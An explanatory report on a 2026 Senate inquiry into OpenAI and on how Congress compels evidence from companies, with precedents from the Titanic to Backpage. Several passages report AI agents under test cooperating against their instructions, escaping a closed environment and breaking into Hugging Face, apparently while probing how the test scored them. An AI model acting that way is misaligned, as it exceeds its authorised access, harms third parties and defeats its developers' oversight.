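# Legislative investigations into existential risk from AI: the US Senate's 2026 inquiry and its precedents

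## What a congressional investigation is, and what counts as existential risk from AI

On 9 September 2026 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, wrote to Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, that he would investigate a hacking incident "along with growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products". *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) quoted the sentence the next day. In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. Members of Congress often question companies about such accidents. Hawley's mention of existential risk was unusual, because the term means, roughly, the risk that humanity dies out, a harm that has not yet occurred.

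In 2025, after three parents had testified to a Senate subcommittee about harm to their children, Hawley demanded documents from technology companies about their chatbots. His office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025) presents that inquiry as one into injuries that had already happened, which is the more common kind of investigation. A year later, as chair of a subcommittee on disaster management, he proposed to investigate an injury that might never happen.

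In a congressional investigation, a committee of the US Congress or its chair gathers facts through letters, interviews, hearings or subpoenas (legal orders to testify or hand over documents). The Constitution does not mention a power to investigate, but the Supreme Court has held that the power to legislate includes one, because a legislature cannot make laws sensibly without information. Most of this work concerns federal agencies, but Congress can also investigate private companies.

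### Committees, chairs and the two-year clock

The two chambers of Congress, the House of Representatives and the Senate, delegate their investigative authority to committees, which divide their work among subcommittees. In its short guide *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024), the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress, gives two conditions for a committee investigation. Its subject must lie within the committee's jurisdiction, as the chamber's rules define it, and the investigation must have a valid legislative purpose, meaning a link to possible lawmaking.

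The majority party in a chamber chairs every standing committee there. The other party's senior member on a committee is called the ranking member. A chair can open an official investigation and call a hearing, but a ranking member can do neither alone. The minority keeps some rights, such as a limited right to call its own witnesses at a hearing. *Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress* (Rapallo, 2026) also lists the right to move for a subpoena, though the motion needs more votes than the minority has.

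Each Congress lasts two years. The 119th began in January 2025 and was due to end on 3 January 2027, so Hawley opened his inquiry with less than four months left and an election still to come. When a chamber's majority changes, its committees get new chairs, who have no duty to continue their predecessors' investigations.

Hawley's subcommittee belongs to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (the Homeland Security Committee). His inquiry did not come from the committee's better-known investigative arm, the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which grew out of Harry Truman's wartime inquiry into fraud and mismanagement in military production.

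### What the word "probe" covers

Axios' *Scoop* reported that OpenAI faced a "Senate probe". The probe then consisted of one letter from one subcommittee chair. Newspapers use the same word for a hearing, a subpoena and a year's work by a special committee with its own lawyers, although the legal duties differ greatly. The table lists the main acts roughly in order of legal force. The last two rows don't quite fit that order, because a special committee is a body that can use the other tools, and Congress delegates audits to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its audit and investigation agency.

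| Act | Who can start it | Must anyone answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Letter from a single member | Any senator or representative | No |
| Letter from a chair | The chair of a committee or subcommittee | No |
| Hearing with invited witnesses | The chair; the minority can add some witnesses | No, a witness may decline |
| Staff interview | Committee staff | No |
| Deposition | A committee with authority to take depositions | Only if a subpoena backs it |
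| Subpoena | A committee or subcommittee, or its chair where the rules allow | Yes, unless a privilege or other legal ground excuses the recipient |
| Special committee | A vote of the House or Senate | Yes, if the chamber grants it subpoena power and it uses that power |
| GAO audit | A law, a committee or a member's request | Federal agencies, yes; private companies, generally no |

Members of Congress relied heavily on the weakest of these tools, the voluntary request, in the summer of 2026. On 31 July House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked Altman for a briefing. On 10 August Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, led dozens of members in letters to OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic. In the letter to OpenAI, which Representative Casar's office (2026) published, the signatories urged Congress to hold hearings and "conduct a full investigation", so they clearly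 did not consider the letter itself an investigation. Both companies replied, but a voluntary request can be expected to bring only some information, which the company chooses. On 2 September Casar called OpenAI's reply insufficient because the company had not released the incident logs requested in the letter, as Representative Casar's office (2026) reported.

Two Democratic senators also sent letters in the same week as Hawley. Blumenthal (2026), of Connecticut, sent OpenAI questions on the same day as Hawley. Chris Van Hollen, of Maryland, called on Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information they could use to assess OpenAI's models, according to Scripps News. Neither request required a reply. Likewise, according to the Justice Department's *Authority of Individual Members of Congress to Conduct Oversight*, executive branch agencies may choose whether to answer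 requests from individual members, including ranking members.

A letter from a committee chair is not binding in itself, but the chair speaks for an official inquiry and can follow up with a hearing or, where the rules permit, a subpoena. A company may leave the letter unanswered, but if it replies, federal law makes it a crime to lie knowingly to Congress about a material fact in an authorised committee investigation, in written answers as well as in testimony.

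The credibility of a subpoena threat depends on the committee, because most Senate chairs need the ranking member's consent to issue a subpoena. Hawley chaired neither of the two Senate panels whose chairs can act without that consent, which according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) are the Homeland Security Committee and its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

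Hearings are the most visible part of a congressional investigation, but they are often a poor way to find things out. In the Senate, a single member can take testimony, witnesses frequently speak under oath, and each questioner has a few minutes. Witnesses can refuse to incriminate themselves, but they have no right to present their own evidence or cross-examine anyone. Committees do much of their fact-finding in private, through calls between staff, voluntary briefings and informal interviews.

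A deposition is a formal interview conducted in private and under oath, with a recording or transcript. Committee lawyers can spend hours on a chain of events without taking up senators' time, and they can check an accusation before anyone repeats it in public. Depositions are probably the most useful of these tools for a technical subject, because the engineers who know what happened are rarely the people a company sends to a hearing. The Homeland Security Committee is one of the few Senate committees with the authority to take them.

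The recipient of a committee's request is legally required to comply only if the request is a subpoena. Refusing to comply with a subpoena can lead to prosecution for contempt of Congress or to a civil suit. Committees prefer to ask first, because voluntary cooperation is quicker and a dispute over a subpoena can outlast the Congress that issued it.

Creating a special or select committee requires a vote of the whole chamber, and so usually the support of the majority's leaders. The advantages of such a committee are staff, time and a single subject. The Congressional Research Service lists 22 prominent special investigations from Watergate in 1973 to the attack on the Capitol in 2021, some of which ran through existing committees. The chamber explicitly authorised staff depositions in 20 of them and authorised investigators to take part in court proceedings in nine. Most of the 22 concerned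 scandals, impeachments or alleged misconduct.

Finally, GAO has expertise and can carry out long investigations. Any member may ask it to investigate, though it may decline. Its auditors work mainly on the federal government. They could examine how agencies buy AI systems or how well a government testing programme works, and the agencies would have to open their records. They have no general right to inspect a private company's records, such as OpenAI's logs.

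### Existential risk, catastrophic risk and AI agents

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Such a loss could occur even if people survive, for example if AI systems took control permanently. A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of mass death or very large damage, short of extinction. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be catastrophic but not by itself existential, because the survivors could rebuild.

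Hawley's letter raised both existential and catastrophic risks. On the first, he told Altman that three researchers at Anthropic had publicly put the chance that AI could kill all human beings within the next decade above 10 per cent, as Axios reported. He also asked what would happen if AI agents hacked into critical infrastructure, banks or utilities, and who would be liable. Those questions concern catastrophic risk at most, and often something smaller. Congress can legislate for catastrophes by funding emergency services, requiring insurance and giving victims a right to sue. After an extinction there would be nobody left to compensate or to learn from what happened, so prevention is the only policy. A subcommittee on disaster management normally deals with preparation, response and recovery, but only preparation applies to the risk of extinction.

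A *frontier developer* is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that builds the most capable general AI models. An *AI agent* is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Unlike a chatbot that answers a question with text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, an agent acts directly on computer systems and can take many actions before anyone checks them.

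The senators' phrase "rogue AI" refers to agents that act outside what their developer authorised, regardless of malice or scale. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined the July incident with a researcher from Redwood Research and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test scored them. These agents were rogue in this sense, but they were very far from threatening humanity's survival.

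### An incident, a product and a future danger

Hawley's sentence combined three subjects of inquiry: a "hacking incident", "new AI products" and "existential risk". An investigator needs different evidence for each and may reach a different kind of conclusion. The Congressional Research Service uses a classification by the political scientist Kenneth Lowande, who sorts the conclusions of oversight reports into findings (what happened), evaluations (judgements of what happened), predictions (what is likely to happen under present conditions) and recommendations.

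An inquiry into an incident can use logs, internal messages, dated decisions and the memories of staff to establish who did what, when, and who knew. It can then make findings and evaluate whether people behaved reasonably given what they knew. When such an inquiry fails, it is usually because investigators lacked access to the evidence. METR's assessment, for example, did not determine when OpenAI became aware of what its agents were doing, a fact presumably recorded in somebody's messages.

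One case is not enough to show that a product is defective. The parents who testified in 2025 could show that their own children had come to harm after using chatbots, but not how often this happens or how much of the harm the chatbots caused. For that, an investigator needs complaint records, test results, data on many users, and design documents that show which risks the company knew of and accepted. The conclusion is an evaluation of the design, and it usually leaves room for dispute about cause and frequency. Hawley called the chatbot harms "predictable results" of a business model built on engagement. He may well be right, but his claim is about the company's choices, and internal documents would support or undermine it better than testimony from families.

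"Allegations" is an odd word for the 10 per cent figure, which is a forecast. An allegation is a claim that somebody did something, and evidence can confirm or refute it. No subpoena could establish whether the forecast is correct, because a danger that has not yet occurred leaves no records. The researchers who gave the figure have technical knowledge that senators lack, and their willingness to say it in public about their own industry deserves some weight, but nobody has a run of past cases from which to calculate it.

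Congress can investigate existential risk from AI without waiting for the harm to occur. The Supreme Court held in *Watkins v. United States* (1957) that the power to investigate extends to laws that are proposed or might be needed. Forecasts also rest on many facts about the present, which a committee can establish in the ordinary way. It can find out what a developer's staff believe about the danger and whether they tell the public the same thing, obtain the results of tests for dangerous abilities, and learn who has the authority to stop a training run and whether anyone has ever used it. These facts don't establish the probability of extinction, but they can show whether a company that considers extinction possible acts accordingly, which is a sound enough basis for a recommendation.

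The July break-in is likewise only partial evidence about existential risk. It is direct evidence that agents under test can cooperate against their instructions and escape a closed environment. An argument that this could lead to extinction also requires that future models be far more capable, that they keep the same tendencies, and that safeguards fail when much more is at stake. Each of these claims is debatable and needs its own evidence.

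Some of that evidence may become harder to get. Investigators can now learn much about an agent's conduct from its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. In his letter to OpenAI, Blumenthal cited warnings from safety researchers, including some the company had relied on for its Hugging Face investigation, that technical changes in its newer model, Astra, could make abuse harder to detect and a similar investigation harder to carry out.

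## How Congress compels private companies to give evidence

The company involved in an accident usually has the best evidence about it, but does not always hand it over, even under subpoena. The courts let Congress demand from a private company almost anything relevant to a possible law, though Congress has only slow and clumsy ways to enforce its demands.

### What the courts allow

The House of Representatives claimed the power to call for witnesses and papers as early as 1792, when it investigated the defeat of General St. Clair's army, according to Justia's *Congressional Investigations*. The leading Supreme Court decision on that power came in 1927 and arose from a 1924 Senate investigation into why the attorney general, Harry Daugherty, had failed to prosecute corruption. The Senate committee subpoenaed his brother Mally, who ran a bank in Ohio, but he did not appear. The Senate ordered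 his arrest. John McGrain, a deputy of the Senate's sergeant at arms, took him into custody, and a federal judge released him.

In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the Senate. It derived the power to investigate from the power to make laws, and held that the power to investigate comes "with process to enforce it". The Senate could compel testimony without naming a bill, as long as Congress could legislate on the subject and the testimony might help it do so.

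By then the Congress that had ordered the arrest was over, and Daugherty could argue that the dispute had ended with it. The Court disagreed, because the Senate is a continuing body. Only about a third of its seats come up at each election, so it can continue or revive a committee's work from one Congress to the next. The House lacks this continuity because all its seats are up for election every two years. An inquiry that begins late in a Congress, as Hawley's did, is therefore more legally secure in the Senate.

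*Watkins v. United States* (1957) added a limit on punishing witnesses who refuse to answer. John Watkins, a labour organiser, testified to the House Un-American Activities Committee in 1954. He answered questions about himself and about people he believed were still Communists, but he refused to name those who had left the party. A court convicted him of contempt, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the committee had never made clear what subject it was investigating. The law punishes a refusal to answer only if the question is pertinent to that subject, so a witness who risks jail by refusing must be able to tell whether it is.

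Two years later, in *Barenblatt v. United States*, the Court upheld a conviction for defying the same committee because the subject was clear enough. *Watkins* therefore mostly governs how a committee asks its questions. If a chair's letter covers both a hacking incident and human extinction, a witness has some grounds to ask which one a question concerns. The chair can fix this by stating the subject and explaining how the question relates to it when the witness objects.

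*Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975) is the most important case for a company's lawyers. The Fund ran coffeehouses near military bases and supported newspapers critical of the Vietnam War. In 1970 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed the Fund's records from its bank. The Fund could not count on the bank to refuse, so it sued the senators, alleging that they only wanted to harass it and scare off its supporters. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, which protects members of Congress from suits over their legislative acts, barred the suit regardless of the senators' motives.

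A company that receives a congressional subpoena generally can't ask a judge to cancel it. It has to comply, negotiate, or refuse and raise its objections if Congress tries to punish it or takes it to court. The United States Servicemen's Fund lost its suit to block a Senate subcommittee's subpoena, but the suit held up the subcommittee for almost five years, which plainly troubled the Supreme Court justices.

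*Trump v. Mazars* (2020) set a stricter test for congressional subpoenas seeking a president's personal papers. People sometimes mistake it for a protection for business because the subpoenas in that case also went to companies. In April 2019 three House committees subpoenaed President Donald Trump's accountants, Mazars USA, and two banks for financial records of Trump, his family and his businesses. Lower courts upheld the subpoenas under the ordinary, lenient test, but the Supreme Court told them to start again with the stricter one. Under that test, a judge must consider whether Congress could get the information elsewhere, whether the subpoena is broader than necessary, how good the evidence of a legislative purpose is, and how heavily the demand burdens the president.

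The Court based the stricter test on the separation of powers. Congress and the president are rivals who have to govern together, and a Congress with an unlimited right to a president's papers could use it to weaken him. That concern doesn't arise with a private company's own papers, because the company isn't a branch of government. The test depends on whose papers Congress wants, and Mazars came under it only because it held a president's records. OpenAI could not invoke the test to protect its own logs.

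Companies do have some protections, which are older and looser. Congress may not use a subpoena to try somebody for a crime or to expose people for the sake of exposure, and the recipient keeps its constitutional rights. But the ban on mere exposure does little to help a witness who wants to sue first, as a July 2026 ruling shows. Ralph de la Torre, the former chief executive of the bankrupt hospital company Steward Health Care, had complained that senators meant only to humiliate him on television. In *De la Torre v. Cassidy*, Judge Millett (2026) wrote for the federal appeals court in Washington that the senators' motives made no difference. The investigation had to further a legitimate task of Congress, and its subject had to fall fairly within the committee's jurisdiction.

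Millett also repeated a line from *Eastland* that a valid inquiry needs "no predictable end result". A committee investigating existential risk therefore need not show beforehand that the answers will settle how large the danger is. An AI company would probably do better to object on jurisdiction. Hawley's subcommittee handles disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, and he would have to explain why a software test belongs there. He could plausibly cite the risk of attacks on infrastructure, which he has asked about. The ruling gives little guidance on inquiries at the edge of a committee's remit, because de la Torre conceded that the committee had jurisdiction in his case.

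Ten days earlier the same court had affirmed the conviction of Peter Navarro, a former White House adviser who ignored a subpoena about the attack on the Capitol, believing that executive privilege excused him. According to Baker McKenzie's *United States court reinforces duty to respond to congressional subpoenas* (2026), the judges accepted that common-law privileges apply to congressional subpoenas, but held that a mistaken belief in a privilege does not excuse ignoring a subpoena. DLA Piper's *Congressional subpoenas* (2026) advises companies to identify objections and privileges, and to talk to the committee where appropriate, because a later contempt case may depend on how the recipient responded.

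### Who may issue a Senate subpoena

Rule XXVI of the Senate's standing rules allows every standing committee and subcommittee to require testimony and documents "by subpoena or otherwise". Each committee's own rules determine who may decide to use that power. The Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* finds that most House committees let the chair decide alone, while most Senate chairs need the ranking member's consent. On the Senate Judiciary Committee, for instance, the chair needs either that consent or a committee vote.

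Hawley could not act alone if the ranking member objected. Under the rules that the Senate Subcommittee on Disaster Management (2025) adopted on 27 February 2025, he had three ways to authorise a subpoena:

- The ranking member approves it.
- The ranking member, once notified, does not object within two days, leaving out weekends and holidays on which the Senate is not in session.
- The ranking member objects, and the subcommittee votes for the subpoena anyway.

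Hawley would then have to notify the chair and ranking member of the full Homeland Security Committee in writing and wait two more days, again excluding weekends. They can agree to waive the wait, but they can't veto the subpoena. Hawley can also skip the wait by certifying in writing that the subpoena is urgent. If nobody objects, the whole process takes about four working days.

Republicans had the majority on the subcommittee, but as the rules are written, a united minority could still block a vote on a subpoena. The *Rules of Procedure of the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs* (2025) allow members to vote on a subpoena by poll, without meeting, but any member can insist on a meeting. The subcommittee can do business at a meeting only if at least one member of the minority is present, and proxies don't count towards the quorum. The minority could therefore insist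 on a meeting and then stay away. That seems unlikely for a subpoena to OpenAI, given how many Democrats had sent the company letters of their own.

Hawley could also bypass his own subcommittee by going to Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the full committee. Paul could issue a subpoena on his own authority after giving the ranking member 72 hours' notice, excluding weekends, or immediately if he certified that it was urgent. This power was new in 2025, and lawyers from Jenner & Block, writing for Bloomberg Law, called it a major expansion of the Senate's ability to investigate. Paul's help would also have mattered for depositions, because the full committee's rules provide for them in detail, while the subcommittee's rule on subpoenas mentions only witnesses and documents "at a hearing".

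### Criminal contempt and the Steward case

If a company or its chief executive defies a subpoena, Congress can seek criminal prosecution, sue in civil court, or make an arrest itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Contempt Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas* describes each route and its obstacles.

Criminal contempt is the best-known way to enforce a congressional subpoena. Under 2 U.S.C. § 192, it is a misdemeanour to wilfully fail to comply with a subpoena, or to appear and refuse to answer a pertinent question. The penalty is one to twelve months in jail and a fine, which under general sentencing law can reach $100,000 for an individual and $200,000 for an organisation. A large AI company could easily pay that fine, so the threat falls mainly on its executives, who can be jailed.

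The committee must first make clear to the witness that it rejects the objection and still requires an answer. In *Quinn v. United States* (1955), the Supreme Court overturned a union official's conviction partly because the committee had failed to do this. The committee then votes to send a contempt resolution to the full House or Senate. In the Senate, opponents can prolong the debate, so a disputed resolution may in practice need 60 of 100 votes. If the resolution passes, section 194 requires the chamber's presiding officer to certify the case to a federal prosecutor, "whose duty it shall be" to take it to a grand jury. An indictment and a trial may follow.

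The Justice Department has long maintained that its prosecutors may decline contempt cases even though the statute uses the word "duty". In April 2022, for example, the House held Navarro and another former White House aide, Dan Scavino, in contempt in the same resolution. The department declined to charge Scavino, but a grand jury indicted Navarro in June, and he later served four months in prison.

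Steward Health Care, which ran 31 hospitals in eight states, filed for bankruptcy in May 2024. The Senate's health committee wanted to know how the company's management had caused the bankruptcy, and on 25 July Bernie Sanders, then the chair, subpoenaed its chief executive, Ralph de la Torre, to testify at a hearing on 12 September. De la Torre's lawyers asked for a postponement, arguing that senators had already decided he was a criminal. The committee replied that he had to attend but could refuse individual questions under the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from being forced to incriminate themselves. He did not attend, and the committee held the hearing without him.

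A week later the committee voted 20 to 0 for both criminal and civil contempt, according to Crowell's *The Risky Fifth* (2026). Rand Paul was the only member who did not join them. The full Senate passed the criminal resolution unanimously on 25 September, two months to the day after the subpoena, which was remarkably fast for Congress.

De la Torre sued the senators on 30 September 2024 and lost, first in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *De la Torre v. Cassidy* (2025), and then before Millett's court on 31 July 2026. His defeat did not oblige anyone to prosecute him. In August 2026, Healthcare Dive reported that Sanders and the committee's new chair, Bill Cassidy, had accused the government of failing to act and asked Attorney General Todd Blanche for an update by 20 August. Almost two years after the Senate's unanimous vote, de la Torre had not been prosecuted and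 had not testified.

On 6 August 2026, the Homeland Security Committee voted along party lines to hold Anthony Fauci, the former government scientist, in contempt and referred him to the Justice Department (Covington, *Fauci contempt vote underscores renewed stakes of congressional testimony*, 2026). Fauci had attended but invoked the Fifth Amendment more than a hundred times. A committee's referral doesn't replace the full Senate vote that normally precedes certification.

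On 16 September, the House held Leon Black, who co-founded the investment firm Apollo, in contempt of Congress for refusing to appear for a deposition about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein or to hand over any nondisclosure agreements. According to the Los Angeles Times' *House holds billionaire Leon Black in contempt of Congress over Epstein investigation* (2026), both parties on the Oversight Committee supported the contempt resolution, and the House approved it 13 days after he missed the deposition. Black had given a voluntary interview in June, but lawmakers said he would not discuss the agreements. It was again up to the Justice Department to decide whether to bring charges.

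Even a successful prosecution may not get investigators the evidence, because it punishes a past refusal and does not order anybody to hand over documents. An executive may well give in to avoid a trial, but one who would rather risk it, or who expects the Justice Department not to prosecute, can keep the evidence.

### The civil suit and the Backpage case

A civil suit is meant to obtain the evidence itself. Under section 1365 of title 28, which Congress passed in 1978, the Senate or an authorised committee can ask the federal district court in Washington to order compliance with a subpoena. The statute doesn't cover subpoenas from the House. Anyone who disobeys the order is in contempt of court, and the judge can fine or detain them until they comply. The Senate's own lawyers bring the case, so the Justice Department has no say in it. The statute largely excludes federal officials acting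 in an official capacity, so it mainly suits cases against private parties such as companies.

The full Senate must first vote to authorise the suit, so a contested case can stall at that vote, as a criminal resolution can. Once the suit is authorised, the risk is delay. The most instructive example is the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' case against Backpage, a classified advertising website, in its inquiry into online sex trafficking.

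The subcommittee's staff asked Backpage for an interview in April 2015, and the subcommittee subpoenaed documents in July. The company objected that the First Amendment protected it as a publisher. The subcommittee then issued a narrower subpoena to the chief executive, Carl Ferrer. According to Inside Political Law's *The Senate's District Court Win in the Backpage Subpoena Fight* (2016), Backpage produced a limited set of documents and Ferrer did not attend the November hearing, which the subcommittee held in front of an empty chair.

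On 29 February 2016 the subcommittee took a resolution on enforcing the subpoena to its parent committee, Homeland Security (Bean, 2020, *Backpage.com Case Key Excerpts from 2016 District Court Opinion Upholding Subpoena*). The Senate adopted the resolution by 96 votes to 0, and the subcommittee applied to the court 12 days later (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2016). By then it sought documents under only three of the subpoena's requests. In *Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations v. Ferrer*, Judge Collyer (2016) found that Ferrer had not made a full search for the documents. She rejected his defences on 5 August and gave him ten days to comply.

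| Date | Step | Months since first request |
|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | Staff ask Backpage for an interview | 0 |
| July 2015 | First subpoena | 3 |
| 1 October 2015 | Narrower subpoena to Ferrer | 6 |
| 19 November 2015 | Ferrer misses the hearing | 7 |
| 17 March 2016 | Senate authorises a suit | 11 |
| 29 March 2016 | Subcommittee applies to the court | 11 |
| 5 August 2016 | Court orders compliance | 16 |
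| 13 September 2016 | Supreme Court refuses to suspend the order | 17 |
| January 2017 | Subcommittee publishes its staff report | 21 |
| May 2017 | Appeals court dismisses the appeal as moot | 25 |

Ferrer asked Collyer to suspend the order, and she refused on 12 August. A divided appeals panel also refused in early September, as Just Security (2016) reported, and Ferrer then went to the Supreme Court. Chief Justice Roberts (2016), in *Ferrer v. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations*, paused the order on 6 September while he waited for the subcommittee's reply, but the Court lifted the pause a week later. Ferrer asked Collyer for more time twice more that month, and she refused both times, according to Bean (2020), in *Backpage.com Case Key Excerpts from 2016 District Court Opinions on Backpage Requests*.

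The subcommittee's staff concluded from Backpage's internal emails that the company had edited advertisements to delete words suggesting that children were for sale. A voluntary briefing would not have revealed this. The appeals court later vacated Collyer's rulings for the subcommittee at Ferrer's request. The Levin Center's *Backpage.com Case Key Excerpts from 2017 Appeals Court Opinion* (2020) explains that the case had become moot because the subcommittee had finished its work and sought nothing more. Other judges can still find Collyer's reasoning persuasive, but it does not bind them.

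The court order came 16 months after the first request, but the court took only about four of those months. The subcommittee spent the other 11 or so on requests, negotiation, a second subpoena and the Senate's vote. The Steward investigation shows that a committee could move faster through that part. If the Senate had passed the health committee's civil resolution along with the criminal one, its lawyers could have been in court by October 2024.

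This probably would not have achieved anything, because de la Torre intended to stay silent and a judge could not have taken away his Fifth Amendment right to do so. Companies have no such right, so civil enforcement works much better for getting a corporation's records than for getting testimony from an executive who fears incriminating himself. An inquiry into OpenAI would mostly need records.

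However, if Hawley had issued a subpoena on 9 September 2026 and OpenAI had resisted as Backpage did, a delay like the ten months between the subpoena to Ferrer and Collyer's order would have pushed a ruling to July 2027, after that Congress had ended. A suit under section 1365 can continue into the next Congress if the Senate or the committee tells the court it still wants the evidence. In 2027, whichever party held the majority would make that decision.

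### Arrest by the Senate

The House and Senate can also enforce a subpoena themselves, without prosecutors or the president, through a power called inherent contempt. The chamber votes to have its sergeant at arms arrest the witness and bring him before it. Members question him and decide whether he has defied them. If he has, they can jail him until he cooperates or as a punishment. The witness can ask a court to release him, as Mally Daugherty did.

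The Senate last made real use of its own power to punish contempt in 1934, against William MacCracken, a lawyer whose clients included airlines. It was investigating government airmail contracts and had subpoenaed his papers. Some clients removed papers from his office, and one of them had its papers torn up. The Senate arrested MacCracken, tried him and sentenced him to ten days in jail. He argued that the Senate could hold a witness only to force him to produce something, and that only the courts could punish him for documents already gone. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Jurney v. MacCracken* (1935).

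Neither chamber has jailed anyone in this way since 1935. *Congressional Subpoenas* (Garvey 2019) calls the power "long-dormant" and discusses changes to House or Senate rules that might revive it against executive branch officials. The power still exists in law and would apply to a technology executive as it did to a banker. But senators would have to spend floor time on a trial and accept their own officers publicly arresting a businessman. Witnesses have often defied the Senate since 1935, and it has always chosen to rely on the other branches for enforcement.

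### False statements and obstruction

Some criminal laws apply before anyone issues a subpoena. Section 1001 of title 18 makes it a crime to lie to a committee, even when not under oath, with a sentence of up to five years in prison. Michael Cohen, a former executive of Donald Trump's company, pleaded guilty under this section in 2018 to making a false written statement to two congressional committees about a building project in Moscow. A chief executive who gives a false answer to a committee chair's letter runs the same risk. Sworn testimony is also subject to perjury law, which carries the same maximum sentence.

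Obstruction is a separate crime. Under section 1505, anyone who corruptly obstructs a congressional inquiry faces up to five years in prison. Under section 1512, corruptly destroying or hiding a record to keep it out of an official proceeding carries up to 20 years. Official proceedings include those before Congress, and the proceeding need not have begun. Prosecutors must prove a corrupt purpose, so a company that keeps routinely deleting old data because it doesn't know about an inquiry commits no crime, but someone who reads a senator's letter and then has the agents' logs wiped may be committing one.

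These laws depend on the Justice Department as much as criminal contempt does, and a prosecution can look political. A grand jury indicted James Comey, the former director of the FBI, in September 2025 on a charge of lying to Congress, and a judge dismissed the case soon afterwards. In July 2026, according to Crowell, the House Judiciary Committee referred Jack Smith, a former special prosecutor, for prosecution over a single passage in an hours-long deposition. Because of such cases, lawyers are likely to advise their clients to put as little as possible in writing and to check every sentence. That makes a company's answers more accurate but less informative, which is a good reason for a committee to ask for the original documents instead.

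## Accidents, product failures and the Year 2000 computer problem: investigations from 1912 to 2020

Congress was investigating dangerous technologies long before AI agents existed, usually because people had already died. In 1912 a Senate subcommittee investigated the sinking of the *Titanic*, and in 2019 a House committee investigated two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Both inquiries are good examples of how to get evidence, the first from reluctant witnesses and the second from company files. An inquiry into existential risk has more in common with the investigations of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Year 2000 computer problem. The 1979 accident did little physical harm to the public, so investigators had to work out how much worse it could have been. The Senate created its Year 2000 committee in 1998, to investigate a fault that would do most of its damage, if it did any,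 on 1 January 2000.

### The *Titanic*, 1912

The *Titanic*, a British liner on its first voyage to New York, struck an iceberg late on 14 April 1912 and sank within three hours, killing about 1,500 people. On 17 April the Senate told its Commerce Committee to investigate. The committee gave the job to a subcommittee of four Republicans and three Democrats, led by William Alden Smith, a Michigan Republican, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2023).

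The ship was British and had sunk in international waters, so Smith could compel its owners and crew to testify only while they were in the United States. J. Bruce Ismay, the chairman of the White Star Line, had survived and hoped to go home quickly with the crew. Smith and another senator travelled to New York to meet him. According to the Titanic Inquiry Project's *The U.S. Senate Inquiry*, they brought a Michigan sheriff, an old ally of Smith's, as a deputy to serve subpoenas. They opened the hearings at the Waldorf-Astoria hotel the next morning, four days after the sinking, so that no important witness could leave first.

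On the second day, Smith listed the people he had decided to subpoena (Titanic Inquiry Project, *United States Senate Inquiry*). They included Ismay, two radio operators, the four surviving officers and more than 20 other crew members. Ismay asked for permission to sail, but Smith told reporters that day that he had refused and had made sure Ismay received another subpoena (UPI, 1912).

This speed secured the witnesses, but it also produced at least one premature finding. UPI reported on 20 April that the subcommittee had "definitely established" that 200 of the victims could have lived if the crew had filled the lifeboats. That figure was far too low, since the boats had room for nearly 1,200 people and only about 700 survived. Even full boats would have left about 1,000 people behind, because British rules set the number of lifeboats by a ship's tonnage and nobody had updated the rules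 for ships of that size.

Another ship, the *Californian*, had stopped in the ice nearby. Its only radio operator had gone to bed shortly before the collision, and its captain, Stanley Lord, did not have him woken when officers saw rockets. The subcommittee learned of the rockets from Ernest Gill, a junior member of the engine crew, who had told his story to a Boston newspaper. Gill and Lord testified on the same day.

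Smith submitted his report on 28 May, six weeks after the sinking. It condemned Lord for not going to help and called for stricter federal inspection of ships. Smith also introduced safety bills that day, according to a press report that the Museum of the City of San Francisco has put online.

Congress dealt with radio first. An act of 23 July 1912 required ships carrying 50 or more people to have a backup power supply for the radio and enough operators to keep one on duty day and night. The Radio Act of 13 August introduced federal licences for stations and operators and gave distress calls priority. Congress had been considering radio licences before the sinking, so the disaster probably did more to speed up that act than to inspire it.

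Congress took almost three years after the *Titanic* sank to pass a lifeboat rule. In January 1914 a conference of seafaring nations in London agreed that everyone on board should have a place in a lifeboat, but the First World War disrupted the treaty. Congress put a similar rule for ocean routes into the Seamen's Act of March 1915, which was mostly about sailors' working conditions. The rule may have contributed to another disaster that July, when the *Eastland*, a Great Lakes excursion steamer, rolled over beside its dock in Chicago and more than 800 people died. The ship was already unstable when its owners added boats and rafts to prepare for the new law.

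### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2019–2020

Smith worked mostly from people's memories, but a century later the House Transportation Committee could read what Boeing's engineers and managers had written to each other years before two 737 MAX planes crashed. A Lion Air MAX fell into the sea off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

Both crashes involved software called MCAS. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. MCAS corrected this by moving part of the tail to push the nose down. But it relied on a single sensor to measure the aircraft's angle, and on both flights that sensor gave a false reading. The software pushed the nose down again and again until the pilots lost control.

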